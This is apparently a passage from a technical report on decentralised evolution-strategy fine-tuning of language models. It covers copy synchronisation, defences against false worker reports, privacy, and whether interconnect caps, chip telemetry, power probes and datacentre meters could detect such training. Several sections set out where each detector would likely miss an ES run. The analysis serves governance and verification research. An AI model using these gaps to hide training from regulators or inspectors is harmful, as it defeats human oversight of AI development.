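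Abdi's group acknowledge that their evidence covers only one model, one new task and one old task. Ba's evidence is weaker for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, because ES taught it too little to show whether learning makes it forget. Its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.8% to 91.0%. Ba's group also concede that ES might preserve abilities less reliably over repeated rounds of training. Training the same model on Countdown with 200 examples and then with several thousand would separate overfitting from drift. Until someone does that, a developer using ES would be wise to test old abilities throughout the run and stop when performance on the new task levels off.

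Spare workers might reduce forgetting even after they stop speeding up training. With normalised rewards, noise moves each parameter by about α/√N per update, and by about α√(T/N) after T updates. With Qiu's Countdown settings, a learning rate α of 0.0005 and a population N of 30, this drift is about 0.002 after 500 updates. A population of 120 would halve it. Abdi's group used a population of 30 and Ba's group 32, so their experiments don't show whether less drift would also reduce forgetting.

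## Keeping copies identical and catching false reports

Each worker that joins a run adds work for the others, which must regenerate its perturbation and add it to their own copies of the model. With n workers and d parameters, each worker's work per update grows in proportion to n × d, or O(nd). Kim and colleagues timed this with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and 16 workers. Each worker took 1.08 seconds to test its own perturbation and 1.43 seconds to apply all 16 messages. Generating random numbers took 0.22 of those 1.43 seconds, and most of the rest went on reading and rewriting billions of parameters 16 times. At the same rate, each of 128 workers would spend over 11 seconds per update applying messages.

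This matters less when the trials are long. Applying 30 perturbations to an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 8 seconds at that rate, which is tolerable if the workers spend a minute or more generating answers. But a worker that joined late and had to replay 12,000 perturbations from the log would need 53 minutes, whereas downloading the current model over a 100 Mbit/s line takes 21 minutes.

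### Cheaper ways to rebuild an update

SeedFlood avoids most of this work by drawing all perturbations from a shared set. For each weight matrix, the clients use a common seed to generate two thin matrices, U and V, with r columns each. A client's own seed picks one column of U and one column of V, and their product is its perturbation of that weight matrix. With r = 32, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible perturbations, so a client can keep a small table, A, with one cell for each. If one message has a scalar of 2 for column 3 of U and column 7 of V, and another has −0.5 for the same pair, the client writes their sum, 1.5, in that cell. After processing all the messages, it calculates the whole update with a single product, U × A × Vᵀ.

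The work falls from O(nd) to O(n + rd) because each extra client adds only a few table entries. In the test with 16 clients, the time to apply messages fell from 1.43 seconds to 0.03 seconds. With thousands of messages, SeedFlood was up to about 2,000 times faster than rebuilding each perturbation separately.

The drawback is that the model can move in only a limited set of directions until the clients draw a new U and V, which they did every 500 updates in the main tests. This seems to do little harm, since on a 2.7-billion-parameter model the restricted perturbations matched Malladi and colleagues' unrestricted ones on average. Drawing new matrices more often usually helped, but with large r it sometimes lowered scores on one task, perhaps because the clients replaced each set of directions before the model had benefited much from it.

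EGGROLL's perturbations are also products of thin matrices, but each worker generates its own matrices. To rebuild an update at rank one, Sarkar and colleagues stack the whole population's lists of numbers into two matrices, scale the rows of one by the rewards, and multiply the two. The number of multiplications still grows with workers times parameters, but a chip can do one large matrix product much faster than a separate pass through all the parameters for each worker.

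### How the copies drift apart

Workers that receive the same seeds and scalars must compute exactly the same parameters from them. Workers never exchange weights, so nothing corrects a copy that differs from the others.

The most damaging fault would be an error in the random numbers. A worker that regenerates the wrong perturbation moves its model in a direction that nobody tested, so it adds noise and learns nothing from that trial. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that a standard function in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, could give different results from the same seed when generating a long list of numbers, and they had to write their own replacement.

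A counter-based generator, which Sarkar's group uses, helps prevent this. It calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list, so no number depends on the ones before it. The software must also assign positions the same way on every chip, however the chip divides the work. Turning the generator's output into normally distributed numbers usually requires functions such as logarithms and cosines, and different hardware may round their results differently. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that rewrites common mathematical functions to perform the same operations in the same order on every chip.

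The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Different types of chip split up large sums differently, so their results often differ in the last digits.

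In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues measured how much this affects language models. They ran three models on three types of Nvidia chip (the A100, L40S and H100), always choosing the most probable next token. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the chips produced different text on 31% to 100% of problems. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

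Different answers don't make the copies drift, though, because each worker reports one reward for whatever text its chip produces, and everyone uses that number. Only the update has to match across workers. If workers add the perturbations one at a time in an agreed order, chips that follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic should all get the same result. The matrix products that make rebuilding fast are riskier, because the usual software adds in a different order on each type of chip. Cooper and colleagues tried seven matrix products at 4 bytes per number, and the A100 and L40S gave different results on all seven. Their software, ReproFuse, fixes the order in advance and gave identical results on all three chips.

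The disagreements were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. If every update differed by that much in the same direction, 500 updates would separate two copies by only 0.25% of one update. Srivastava and colleagues saw larger and growing differences when they trained the same model on different chips, but they used backpropagation in separate runs, where a small difference in the weights changes the next gradient and so grows. ES workers all apply the same scalars, so their rounding errors add up but do not feed back in this way.

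Storing each parameter in 2 bytes makes the problem worse. Two results that differ by a few millionths can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the stored values differ by as much as 0.8%. Using 4 bytes per parameter avoids most of this, but an 8-billion-parameter model then takes up 32 GB instead of 16 GB.

Even workers with identical chips can end up with different parameters if they add a perturbation and later subtract it. With four significant digits, 0.9996 + 0.0008 rounds to 1.000, and subtracting 0.0008 leaves 0.9992 instead of 0.9996. Workers that test different perturbations are left with different rounding errors. A worker can prevent this by keeping an untouched copy of its parameters, or by adding the perturbation's effect during the calculation, as EGGROLL does.

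### Finding and repairing a mismatch

Workers can test whether their copies match by exchanging checksums, short codes calculated from all the parameters. Srivastava and colleagues use 32-byte codes that change completely if a single bit of the model changes. If two workers save a code after each of 500 updates, they can find the first mismatch in about nine comparisons by checking the middle of the run and repeatedly halving the part that contains it. But a checksum can't distinguish a harmless rounding difference from a broken random number generator, so workers with mixed hardware and inexact arithmetic would do better to compare the model's loss on a fixed piece of text.

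The simplest repair is to send the whole model. Sending 16 GB to one machine at an upload speed of 100 Mbit/s takes 21 minutes, which adds about 4% to a run of 500 one-minute updates. But a single machine would need ten hours to send the model to each of 29 others, so the workers would have to pass the copy along to one another.

### Slow and missing workers

If one of 30 workers in an ES disappears, the others can average the remaining 29 results, and the estimated gradient becomes only slightly noisier. But the workers must agree on which results to count. A worker may lose its connection after sending its reward to only some of the others, and their copies of the model would then differ. A server can prevent this by setting a deadline and publishing the list of accepted rewards.

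A deadline may also bias the training. A perturbation that makes the model write longer answers takes longer to test, so its result is more likely to arrive late. If the server discards late results, the model could learn to write short answers even where longer ones earn higher rewards. Capping the length of every answer and waiting for all the trials would avoid this, though some machines would sit idle while they wait.

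When there is no server, it helps if a client can apply each message without knowing the others. SeedFlood allows this because its scalars are slopes from two-point trials. A late message therefore still produces the right change, apart from rounding. If it arrives after the clients have replaced U and V, they would need the old matrices, which they can regenerate from the common seed.

SeedFlood's test of delayed flooding, in which messages travelled only a few hops per update, suggests that temporary differences between copies do little harm. At four hops per update, the most distant clients received messages about four updates late, so they measured slopes on a slightly different model, yet the small model in the test learned just as well. Missing several recent updates changes a model far more than rounding errors of a few millionths, so this is also indirect evidence that small numerical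 drift wouldn't harm learning. But Kim and colleagues assume a fixed network in which every client stays connected, and they did not test what happens when clients leave mid-run.

### What a false report can do

A worker may also send a wrong number on purpose, and one such report could ruin the model. Suppose ten workers test the same perturbation, nine report a slope of 1, and the tenth reports −1,000. The average is −99.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction, about 99 times as far as it should.

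A subtler attacker would try to teach the model something, such as a particular wrong answer. It could measure the slope of a loss that falls when the model gives that answer, and add this to its honest slope. Cai and colleagues, who developed FeedSign, point out that the shared seed fixes the direction, so an attacker can change only the size and sign of the step. But honest clients train the model under the same restriction, over thousands of updates, so it doesn't rule out this attack.

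*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization* (Neto, Bakshi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called CYBER-0. For each perturbation, the server discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scalars and averages the rest. In the example above, discarding two from each end would restore the average to 1.

Neto's group tested this against attackers who could see every honest report. The attackers all sent a value near the bottom of the honest range if the honest average was positive, or near the top if it was negative, so that trimming couldn't remove all of them. On handwritten digit recognition, CYBER-0 reached 87.1% accuracy when one-eighth of the clients were dishonest, 80.8% with a quarter and 60.3% with three-eighths. The same kind of trimming on full gradients reached 86.6%, 74.8% and 36.0% under an attack designed for it.

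*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) extended the method and tested more attacks. On the same digit task, 10 of 40 clients were dishonest. The most damaging attack left CYBER-0 with 69.9% accuracy and full-gradient trimming with 41.7%, compared with 91.0% for ordinary training without an attack. CYBER-0's advantage disappeared when both methods first averaged each client's report with the reports most similar to it, with worst results of 58.9% for CYBER-0 and 58.5% for full-gradient trimming.

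Both groups also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. In the 2025 tests, 3 of 12 clients were dishonest, and the table shows the result for the worst of four attacks. The 2024 results are for the attack described above.

| Task | Egger and colleagues, no attack | Worst attack | Neto and colleagues, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
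| Topic of a question (TREC) | 94.7% | 87.7% | 95.8% | 78.2% |
| Whether one text implies another (SNLI) | 84.3% | 76.1% | 84.6% | 60.1% |

The much larger losses in 2024 probably came from how the data were divided. Neto's group gave each client its own set of labels, while Egger's group divided the labels unevenly but less strictly. When Neto's group spread the labels evenly, the attack lowered the score on SNLI only to 80.0%. Clients with very different data measure very different slopes, so a false report is harder to distinguish from an honest one, and the server is more likely to discard an honest client whose data are unusual. Trimming should therefore work better for strangers who train on the same problems than for hospitals with different kinds of patients.

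### Voting, and its limits

FeedSign counts only one-bit votes, so a false report can't change the size of a step. Cai's group tested it on a 125-million-parameter model with one dishonest client out of five. On 10 of 11 language tasks, FeedSign scored higher than a version that averages the reported slopes, for example 83.2% against 79.0% on film-review sentiment. However, the dishonest client always reversed its vote in FeedSign but sent a random number in the other version, so the gap depends partly on how large those numbers were.

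A vote can fail well before dishonest clients are in the majority. In a 25-client test on images, three attackers were enough to damage FeedSign's training. The correct direction then wins only if at least 13 of the 22 honest clients vote for it. Each honest client measures the slope on a small sample of data, so its vote is often wrong. If honest clients vote correctly less than about 57% of the time, three attackers can make most updates go in the wrong direction.

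Trimming and voting both require several clients to test the same perturbation. In the 2017 algorithm and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, each perturbation gets only one score, so there is nothing to compare it with. Discarding the highest and lowest rewards across different perturbations would throw away the most informative trials. Replacing rewards with ranks at least prevents a false report from counting for more than the best honest one could. A developer could also give each perturbation to three workers and take the middle score, but this would triple the computation. No voting rule can withstand a dishonest majority, which one person could create in an open network by registering many workers under different names.

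### Rerunning a trial

If everyone has the training problems, a checker can test a report by regenerating the perturbation from the seed, running the changed model on the same problems, and comparing the resulting reward with the reported one. Rerunning one in 20 trials, chosen at random, adds 5% to the computation. If a worker falsifies 50 reports, the checker has a 92% chance of catching at least one, but a single false report has a 95% chance of going undetected. Random checks therefore work best alongside a limit on how much one report can change the model.

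Rounding makes this harder, because an honest rerun on another machine may not match the original bit for bit. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, a mismatch is therefore not enough to show that someone cheated. The set-up matters as well as the chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) covers 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Cooper and colleagues report that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across them.

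A checker that tolerates small differences leaves room for cheating, because an ES learns from small differences. Two perturbed models tested on 16 problems often solve the same number or differ by one. If the checker accepts an error of one problem, a dishonest worker can break every tie either way. Two-point slopes are even more sensitive. With a perturbation scale of 0.001, the formula divides the difference in loss by 0.002, so an error of 0.0002 in that difference changes the slope by 0.1.

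Exact arithmetic would remove the need for a tolerance. With ReproFuse, the text matched on all three types of chip in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, only one problem differed, because of a part of the model that ReproFuse does not cover. But to get exact results, ReproFuse avoids tensor cores, the specialised circuits that give an H100 most of its speed. Most layers ran faster on the L40S, normally the weaker chip, than on the H100. Cooper and colleagues tested only Nvidia hardware and describe exact agreement between manufacturers as an open problem.

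Srivastava and colleagues instead have the original machine calculate at higher precision, round its results, and record which way it rounded the doubtful ones so that the checker can copy those decisions. This gave identical models on three types of chip, but the record took up about 20 MB per training step for a model with only 117 million parameters. Messages would no longer be tiny if every update included this record, although a worker could keep it on disk until someone challenges the update. It may be easier to rerun the work on a machine with the same type of chip, software and batch size, since Srivastava's group got identical results from repeated runs on one type of chip.

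### What the scalars reveal about private data

In federated learning, others can't rerun a client's trial if the client keeps its data secret, and the scalars can reveal something about that data. *Three Birds, One Stone* (Cai, Zheng et al., 2026) cites research showing that an attacker can reconstruct training data from full gradients. A scalar reveals much less, because it measures the gradient along only one direction. Two hundred scalars give an attacker 200 equations for billions of unknowns. A FeedSign client sends only one bit per update, so it can't leak a long document, but 10,000 updates could easily hold a password or telephone number.

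An attacker may still be able to check whether a client holds a certain text without reconstructing the client's data. In FedKSeed, the federated system that reuses a fixed pool of seeds, clients measure each slope on a single training example. A dishonest server could rebuild the client's model, regenerate the perturbation and calculate the slope for the suspected text. A close match would be strong evidence that the client holds it. Averaging each slope over many examples would make this test less reliable but wouldn't guarantee privacy. Neto and colleagues likewise describe the privacy from compression alone as weak.

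Differential privacy guarantees that the result looks almost the same whether or not any particular record was in a client's data. To achieve this, each client limits the size of its scalar and adds random noise to it. An ES needs noise on only one number per perturbation, whereas first-order training needs it on every entry of the gradient.

The noise still makes the average less accurate. Suppose clients limit their slopes to between −1 and 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 clients, the noise in the average is about 1, as large as the largest possible slope, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 clients. Privacy also weakens with every scalar a client releases. To give the same overall protection for 10,000 updates as for one, each client must add roughly 100 times as much noise to each update, which is a particular disadvantage for a method that needs many updates.

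The 2026 system, pAirZero, lets nearby devices transmit their noisy scalars by radio simultaneously. The signals add up in the air, so the server receives only the total, and interference on the channel supplies part of the noise. Its accuracy was comparable to that of training without privacy protection, but the test used a model with only 125 million parameters. Scattered machines would need another way to combine their scalars. The noise would also make dishonest clients harder to catch, because a false report of 10 looks like an honest slope with noise added.

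## Whether limits on network traffic can still reveal training

Training a large model has usually required thousands of chips joined by very fast links. Regulators and researchers have therefore treated fast links as a sign of training, and some have proposed slowing them to prevent training. An evolution strategy (ES) needs almost no traffic between workers, but the same is true of some other methods, so the difference ES makes depends on how strict the limit is.

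### Fast links in US reporting rules

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips, and had networking of over 100 Gbit/s. The department then proposed raising the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). The proposed rule applied to machines "transitively connected" at that speed, so two machines linked only through a third would belong to the same cluster (Federal Register, 2024). The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the 300 Gbit/s condition never took effect.

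Sites linked by ordinary internet connections would not have counted as one cluster under this definition, whatever training method they used. DiLoCo-type training already works at around 100 Mbit/s, 3,000 times slower than the proposed threshold, so using an ES would have made no further difference. The proposed rule would also have required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, however slow its links were. A company could have kept its sites off the government's list of clusters by scattering such a run, but it would still have had to report the run.

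### Capping the traffic between groups of chips

An interconnect limit physically caps how much data a group of AI chips can exchange with chips outside the group. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes an early version that came out of a Commerce Department request for comment. It would have held chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised group. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, proposed a similar mechanism called the "fixed set", which would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed list of other chips. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative, because no such chips exist, but considers limits in the surrounding equipment feasible in the near term.

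In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put the cap on traffic in the networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. They have in mind an agreement between countries such as the United States and China, with inspectors and security cameras checking the cables and switches. The inspected country would not have to reveal its code, data or model weights. The chips could still serve a model to users, because sending text takes far less bandwidth than sending gradients.

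Their example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, running on pods of 128 H100 chips:

1. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives a gradient of 812 GB every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. A pod that serves the model needs at most about 85 KB/s for its text, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. Low-communication training might make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which reduces the training traffic to 13.1 MB/s.
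4. A cap of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s, in each direction leaves enough room for the text but makes even this low-communication training about 100 times slower.

Scher and Thiergart call these figures illustrative. They assumed that better training methods could reduce traffic 10,000-fold, which was generous, as Covenant-72B later achieved about 4,400-fold. Loading the model into a pod under the cap would take 75 days, so they suggest a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.

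In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent an average of about 1 GB/s between the machines, and serving text sent about 10 KB/s. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. At the 1 MB/s limit they propose for this set-up, 100 GB would still take 28 hours to send. They conclude that the mechanism withstands DiLoCo, but say their prototype is unrealistic in several ways.

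In their results, generating images produced up to 700 KB/s of traffic, which fits under a 1 MB/s cap but is more than five times Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s. A country that accepted the stricter cap might have to give up some image generation or allow exceptions for it.

### An evolution strategy at 1 Mbit/s

These proposals rest on calculations and tests for first-order training. The papers that developed ES and related methods for language models give the message sizes but treat traffic as an engineering problem. The conclusions below about ES under a traffic cap are inferences from combining the two, and no experiment here has confirmed them.

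The table shows how long one exchange would take for a model with 8 billion parameters, using the message sizes from the earlier comparison of methods.

| Method | Data per exchange | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange, every step | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| DiLoCo-type training, every 30 steps | 220 MB | 18 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning with compressed weight updates | 120 MB | 10 seconds | 16 minutes |
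| Seed-and-scalar ES, 30 trials | 240 bytes | 0.02 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

An evolution strategy (ES) saves seconds per exchange at household internet speeds but much more at 1 Mbit/s, where the saving grows with model size. At that speed, a Covenant-72B participant would need 4.4 hours to upload each 2 GB update after 20 minutes of computing, so the run would be more than 13 times slower even if downloads took no time. For a 671-billion-parameter model, a weight update compressed 100-fold would take 29 hours to arrive, while the ES message would still take 2 milliseconds.

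Larger populations hardly change this. Sending the rewards for EGGROLL's largest population, 1,048,576, would take 34 seconds per update at 4 bytes per reward. Each worker also has to load the starting model once, but a pod that serves the model has to do the same.

If an ES makes one update a minute, its 240 bytes per update average 4 bytes per second. That is about 20,000 times less than the text traffic that Scher and Thiergart's cap is meant to allow, because a worker never sends out the answers it generates. Scher and Thiergart warn that interconnect limits could stop working if training came to need less communication between pods than inference does, though they thought it unlikely that better methods would achieve this. In theory, fine-tuning with an ES already does.

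Existing ES software that sends out the full parameters would still be too slow under the cap. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each update would take 36 hours, and a run of 500 updates would take about two years. But the software looks easy to change, so a regulator couldn't count on this obstacle to last.

A monitor can measure more than the volume of traffic. Kryś and colleagues suggest that investigators might detect a run split between cloud providers from the amount of data each group of machines exchanges and the internet addresses it contacts. An ES exchanges little data, but its workers must still contact each other because they need each other's results for every update. INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes, whereas an ES might do so every minute. Regular contact is weak evidence by itself, since much ordinary software behaves the same way. Stronger evidence would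 be a pod that is declared to be serving customers but keeps its chips busy while sending out almost no text. To detect this, a monitor would need to measure chip activity as well as network traffic.

### The runs that the limit targets

One defense of interconnect limits is that they are meant to stop large training runs, which an ES can't yet do. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training because the computation it uses is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be. Even for a tiny model, EGGROLL's pre-training run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, so a developer who tried to avoid the cap by using an ES would probably lose more time to the extra computation than to the cap.

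Fine-tuning runs are much smaller. Rahman cites a proposed international agreement that would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³, among the strictest limits suggested. An ES run on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model might have 500 updates and 6,000 answers per update, each 1,000 tokens long. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the run would need about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fortieth of the proposed fine-tuning limit.

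Such a run wouldn't need to be scattered either. Scher and Thiergart cite a speed of about 1,000 tokens per second for this model on 16 chips. At that rate, one pod of 128 chips could generate all the answers in just over four days, without exchanging data with other pods. The same pod could also fine-tune the model by backpropagation, reaching 10²³ operations in about 23 days at 40% of the chips' full speed. An interconnect limit that allows pods of this size therefore leaves a good deal of fine-tuning undetected, whatever the method. Using an ES adds to that amount only for jobs too big for one pod.

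This reply depends on the assumption that the danger lies in pre-training. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that international agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference. If a single fine-tuning run could give widely available models a dangerous ability, a rule aimed at large pre-training runs would miss it.

### The size of each group

A pod must be able to hold the model to score a perturbation of it, however small the messages become. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB available on a server with eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart mention pods of four chips as a way for a data centre to show that it isn't running very large models. Four H100s have 320 GB, enough for at most 160 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the chips also need working memory.

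Two small pods could each hold half the model, but the cap would then apply to the activations they exchanged. These amount to 16,384 values per token, or about 33 KB at 2 bytes each. A 1 Mbit/s link would carry fewer than four tokens per second, so one pair of pods would need about 18 days to generate the 6,000 answers for a single update. For first-order training split by layers, Scher and Thiergart similarly calculate that 128 pods in a chain would process 12.5 tokens per second, and that even a 100-fold improvement would leave the chain about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

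Small pods would therefore stop scattered ES fine-tuning of large models, but they would also stop anyone from serving those models. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips partly because larger pods serve a model more efficiently. Backpropagation takes so much extra memory that a regulator can look for a pod size large enough to serve a model but too small for first-order training. An ES worker needs about as much memory as a server, so no pod size would allow a group to serve a model while preventing it from testing perturbations of the same model.

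Rahman recommends that governments set registration thresholds for clusters based on memory as well as computing power. The argument is about first-order training, but memory is also a better measure than computing power for an ES, because every worker must hold a full copy of the model. A threshold low enough to cover ES workers would also cover many companies that only serve models. That may be acceptable for a registration rule, which requires owners to identify themselves, but much less so for a physical cap on what their chips can do.

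### Two views of detectability

Kryś and colleagues argue that scattered training makes AI development harder to detect and, where there is no central coordinator, harder to stop. A developer who divides a run between several cloud providers may stay below the size at which each provider would ask questions. They say that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with this. They expect the later stages of training to be the easiest to scatter, because reinforcement learning can involve 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass. They don't discuss ES, but it would fit their argument well because it has no backward passes.

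*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, takes the opposite view. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could together supply enough computing power for a frontier model, so a government could track their chip purchases wherever they put the chips. Cloud companies already record how much their customers use, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run between them. The article adds that a secret network of large sites would need huge amounts of new fibre-optic cable, and laying it would be easy to notice.

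The point about cable has weakened the most since the article appeared. The largest DiLoCo-trained model it cited had 10 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has since shown that a model seven times larger can train over the internet. DiLoCo-type training was therefore enough to weaken this argument, even without an ES. The point about ownership is stronger because it doesn't depend on traffic, and Kryś and colleagues agree that export controls and other limits on access to chips remain useful.

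The two sides are partly discussing different developers. Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for companies building frontier models, but it barely covers someone fine-tuning a downloadable model on a few dozen machines, who would never appear on a list of a dozen companies. Transformer doesn't discuss ES either, though it warns that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips and could remove some of the signs that governments rely on. Household connections were already fast enough for such a small developer to use compressed first-order methods. ES would matter to a monitor mainly if governments adopted caps near 1 Mbit/s, and as of 2026 such caps exist only as proposals and prototypes.

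## Which other signs of training remain

A machine that exchanges almost no data still draws power, fills its memory, occupies a building and has an owner. Researchers have designed detectors and inspections to look for these signs. Most of the technical methods assume that training uses backpropagation, which evolution strategies don't use.

An ES worker spends most of its time running a model to generate text, as a server does for customers. It differs only when it perturbs the model before a trial and when it applies the update afterwards. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the update might take 8 seconds after a minute of generating answers. A detector would have to recognise those seconds, or something unusual about the minute before them.

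### Readings from the chip

Nvidia's chips continuously report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop's to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The telemetry readings contain nothing about a model's weights or data, so a cloud company could share them without exposing its customers' secrets.

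Their classifier divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A set of 400 decision trees then votes on whether the chip is training a model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and raised a false alarm on 3.1% of other work. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips doing only inference would set off about 300 false alarms in each window. Accuracy was above 99% on types of chip the classifier had not been trained on. It fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases of deliberately disguised training, when the classifier had not been trained on that disguise.

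A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. This difference is a physical sign of training, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that developers can't remove it without giving up the step that updates the weights. An evolution strategy (ES) is an exception because it updates the weights using extra inference instead of a backward pass.

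Rahman and Tajdari did not include an ES among their training runs. The closest cases were nine set-ups that ran an image-recognition network forwards only, which they counted as non-training in a separate analysis of how intensively programs use a chip's memory and processors. An ES worker would also lack some other signs the classifier uses. It stores no gradients, so its memory would fill up like a server's, and the chips within a site would not exchange the bursts of data that the classifier learned to associate with large training runs.

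Unlike an ES, decentralised reinforcement learning needs at least one site to compute gradients, and a detector could find that site. The workers that generate answers would look like servers in both cases.

The timing of the work might still distinguish ES from serving customers. Customers send requests at irregular times, whereas ES workers all start together, finish their longest answers and wait for the rewards. The readings might show this rhythm and the 8 seconds spent rewriting parameters. But SeedFlood's faster way of rebuilding updates would cut the rewriting to about a tenth of a second, which one reading per second could easily miss. The classifier learned to recognise every disguise once its training data included examples, so recordings of real ES runs might be enough to train it to recognise this pattern too. This would be easy to test, since Qiu and colleagues' method runs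 on the same chips that Rahman and Tajdari used.

### Power measured from outside

Software under the operator's control reads the chip's own counters, so an inspector who distrusts the operator needs either tamper-resistant hardware or a separate instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI computing.

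The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power draw during the optimizer update, when the chip applies the gradient to the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, which would explain why the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. In their tests, the hardest kind of disguised training escaped the classifier in 12% to 52% of cases. Adding a rule that looks for the dip cut this to 2% or less.

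This study tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update. All three include a backward pass, so neither this study nor the one on chip readings tested forward-only training.

The dip nevertheless suggests that a probe could detect ES. Applying an ES update also consists mostly of reading and rewriting parameters, as Kim and colleagues' timings showed. But an ES worker must generate billions of random numbers, which could raise its power draw and make the dip shallower. It would also update less often. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection contained at least one complete update, but if an ES worker generates answers for 60 seconds and then updates for 8, a five-second recording made at a random time has only a 19% chance of overlapping the update. If the update takes a tenth of a second, the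 chance falls to about 8%.

An inspector would therefore have to record continuously. A single dip would prove little, because a server also rewrites its memory when it loads a different model, but a dip every minute for eight hours would be much harder to explain that way.

A meter on the building's power supply would be simpler than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for such a meter. In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, about once a second. The detector follows this cycle even as its speed drifts. On simulated data, using a meter that took at least two readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In small-scale training, the most effective concealment method required 93% to 267%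 more computation to reach the same loss.

This detector would probably miss an ES. It searches for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, but an ES that updates once a minute repeats only 0.017 times a second. The search could cover slower cycles, but a five-minute recording would contain only about five one-minute cycles. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that their method detects a regular schedule, so regular work other than training can trigger it.

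Small training runs are also harder to detect. The detector looks for one dominant training run that uses 90% of the simulated data centre's computing power. Four small fine-tuning runs, which together use 5%, are part of the background whether or not the large run is present. A fine-tuning job on a few dozen chips in a large building would be just as hard to pick out if it used ordinary backpropagation.

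### Rerunning declared work

If an ES worker looks like a server from outside, an inspector can ask what it was serving. The operator could honestly reply that some of the chips were testing models, because an ES trial is in effect a test. AI companies test models all the time, and their tests produce just as little traffic. The main difference is that ordinary testing uses the same weights each time, while ES changes them for every trial.

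An inspector could find that difference by rerunning some of the work. Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival countries might do this without showing each other their secrets. Devices on the network cables turn all traffic into hashes, short codes that commit the operator to its records without revealing them. The operator keeps the full records and declares which model produced each output. The inspector later picks some outputs at random, and a sealed computer in the operator's building regenerates them with the declared weights and reports whether they match.

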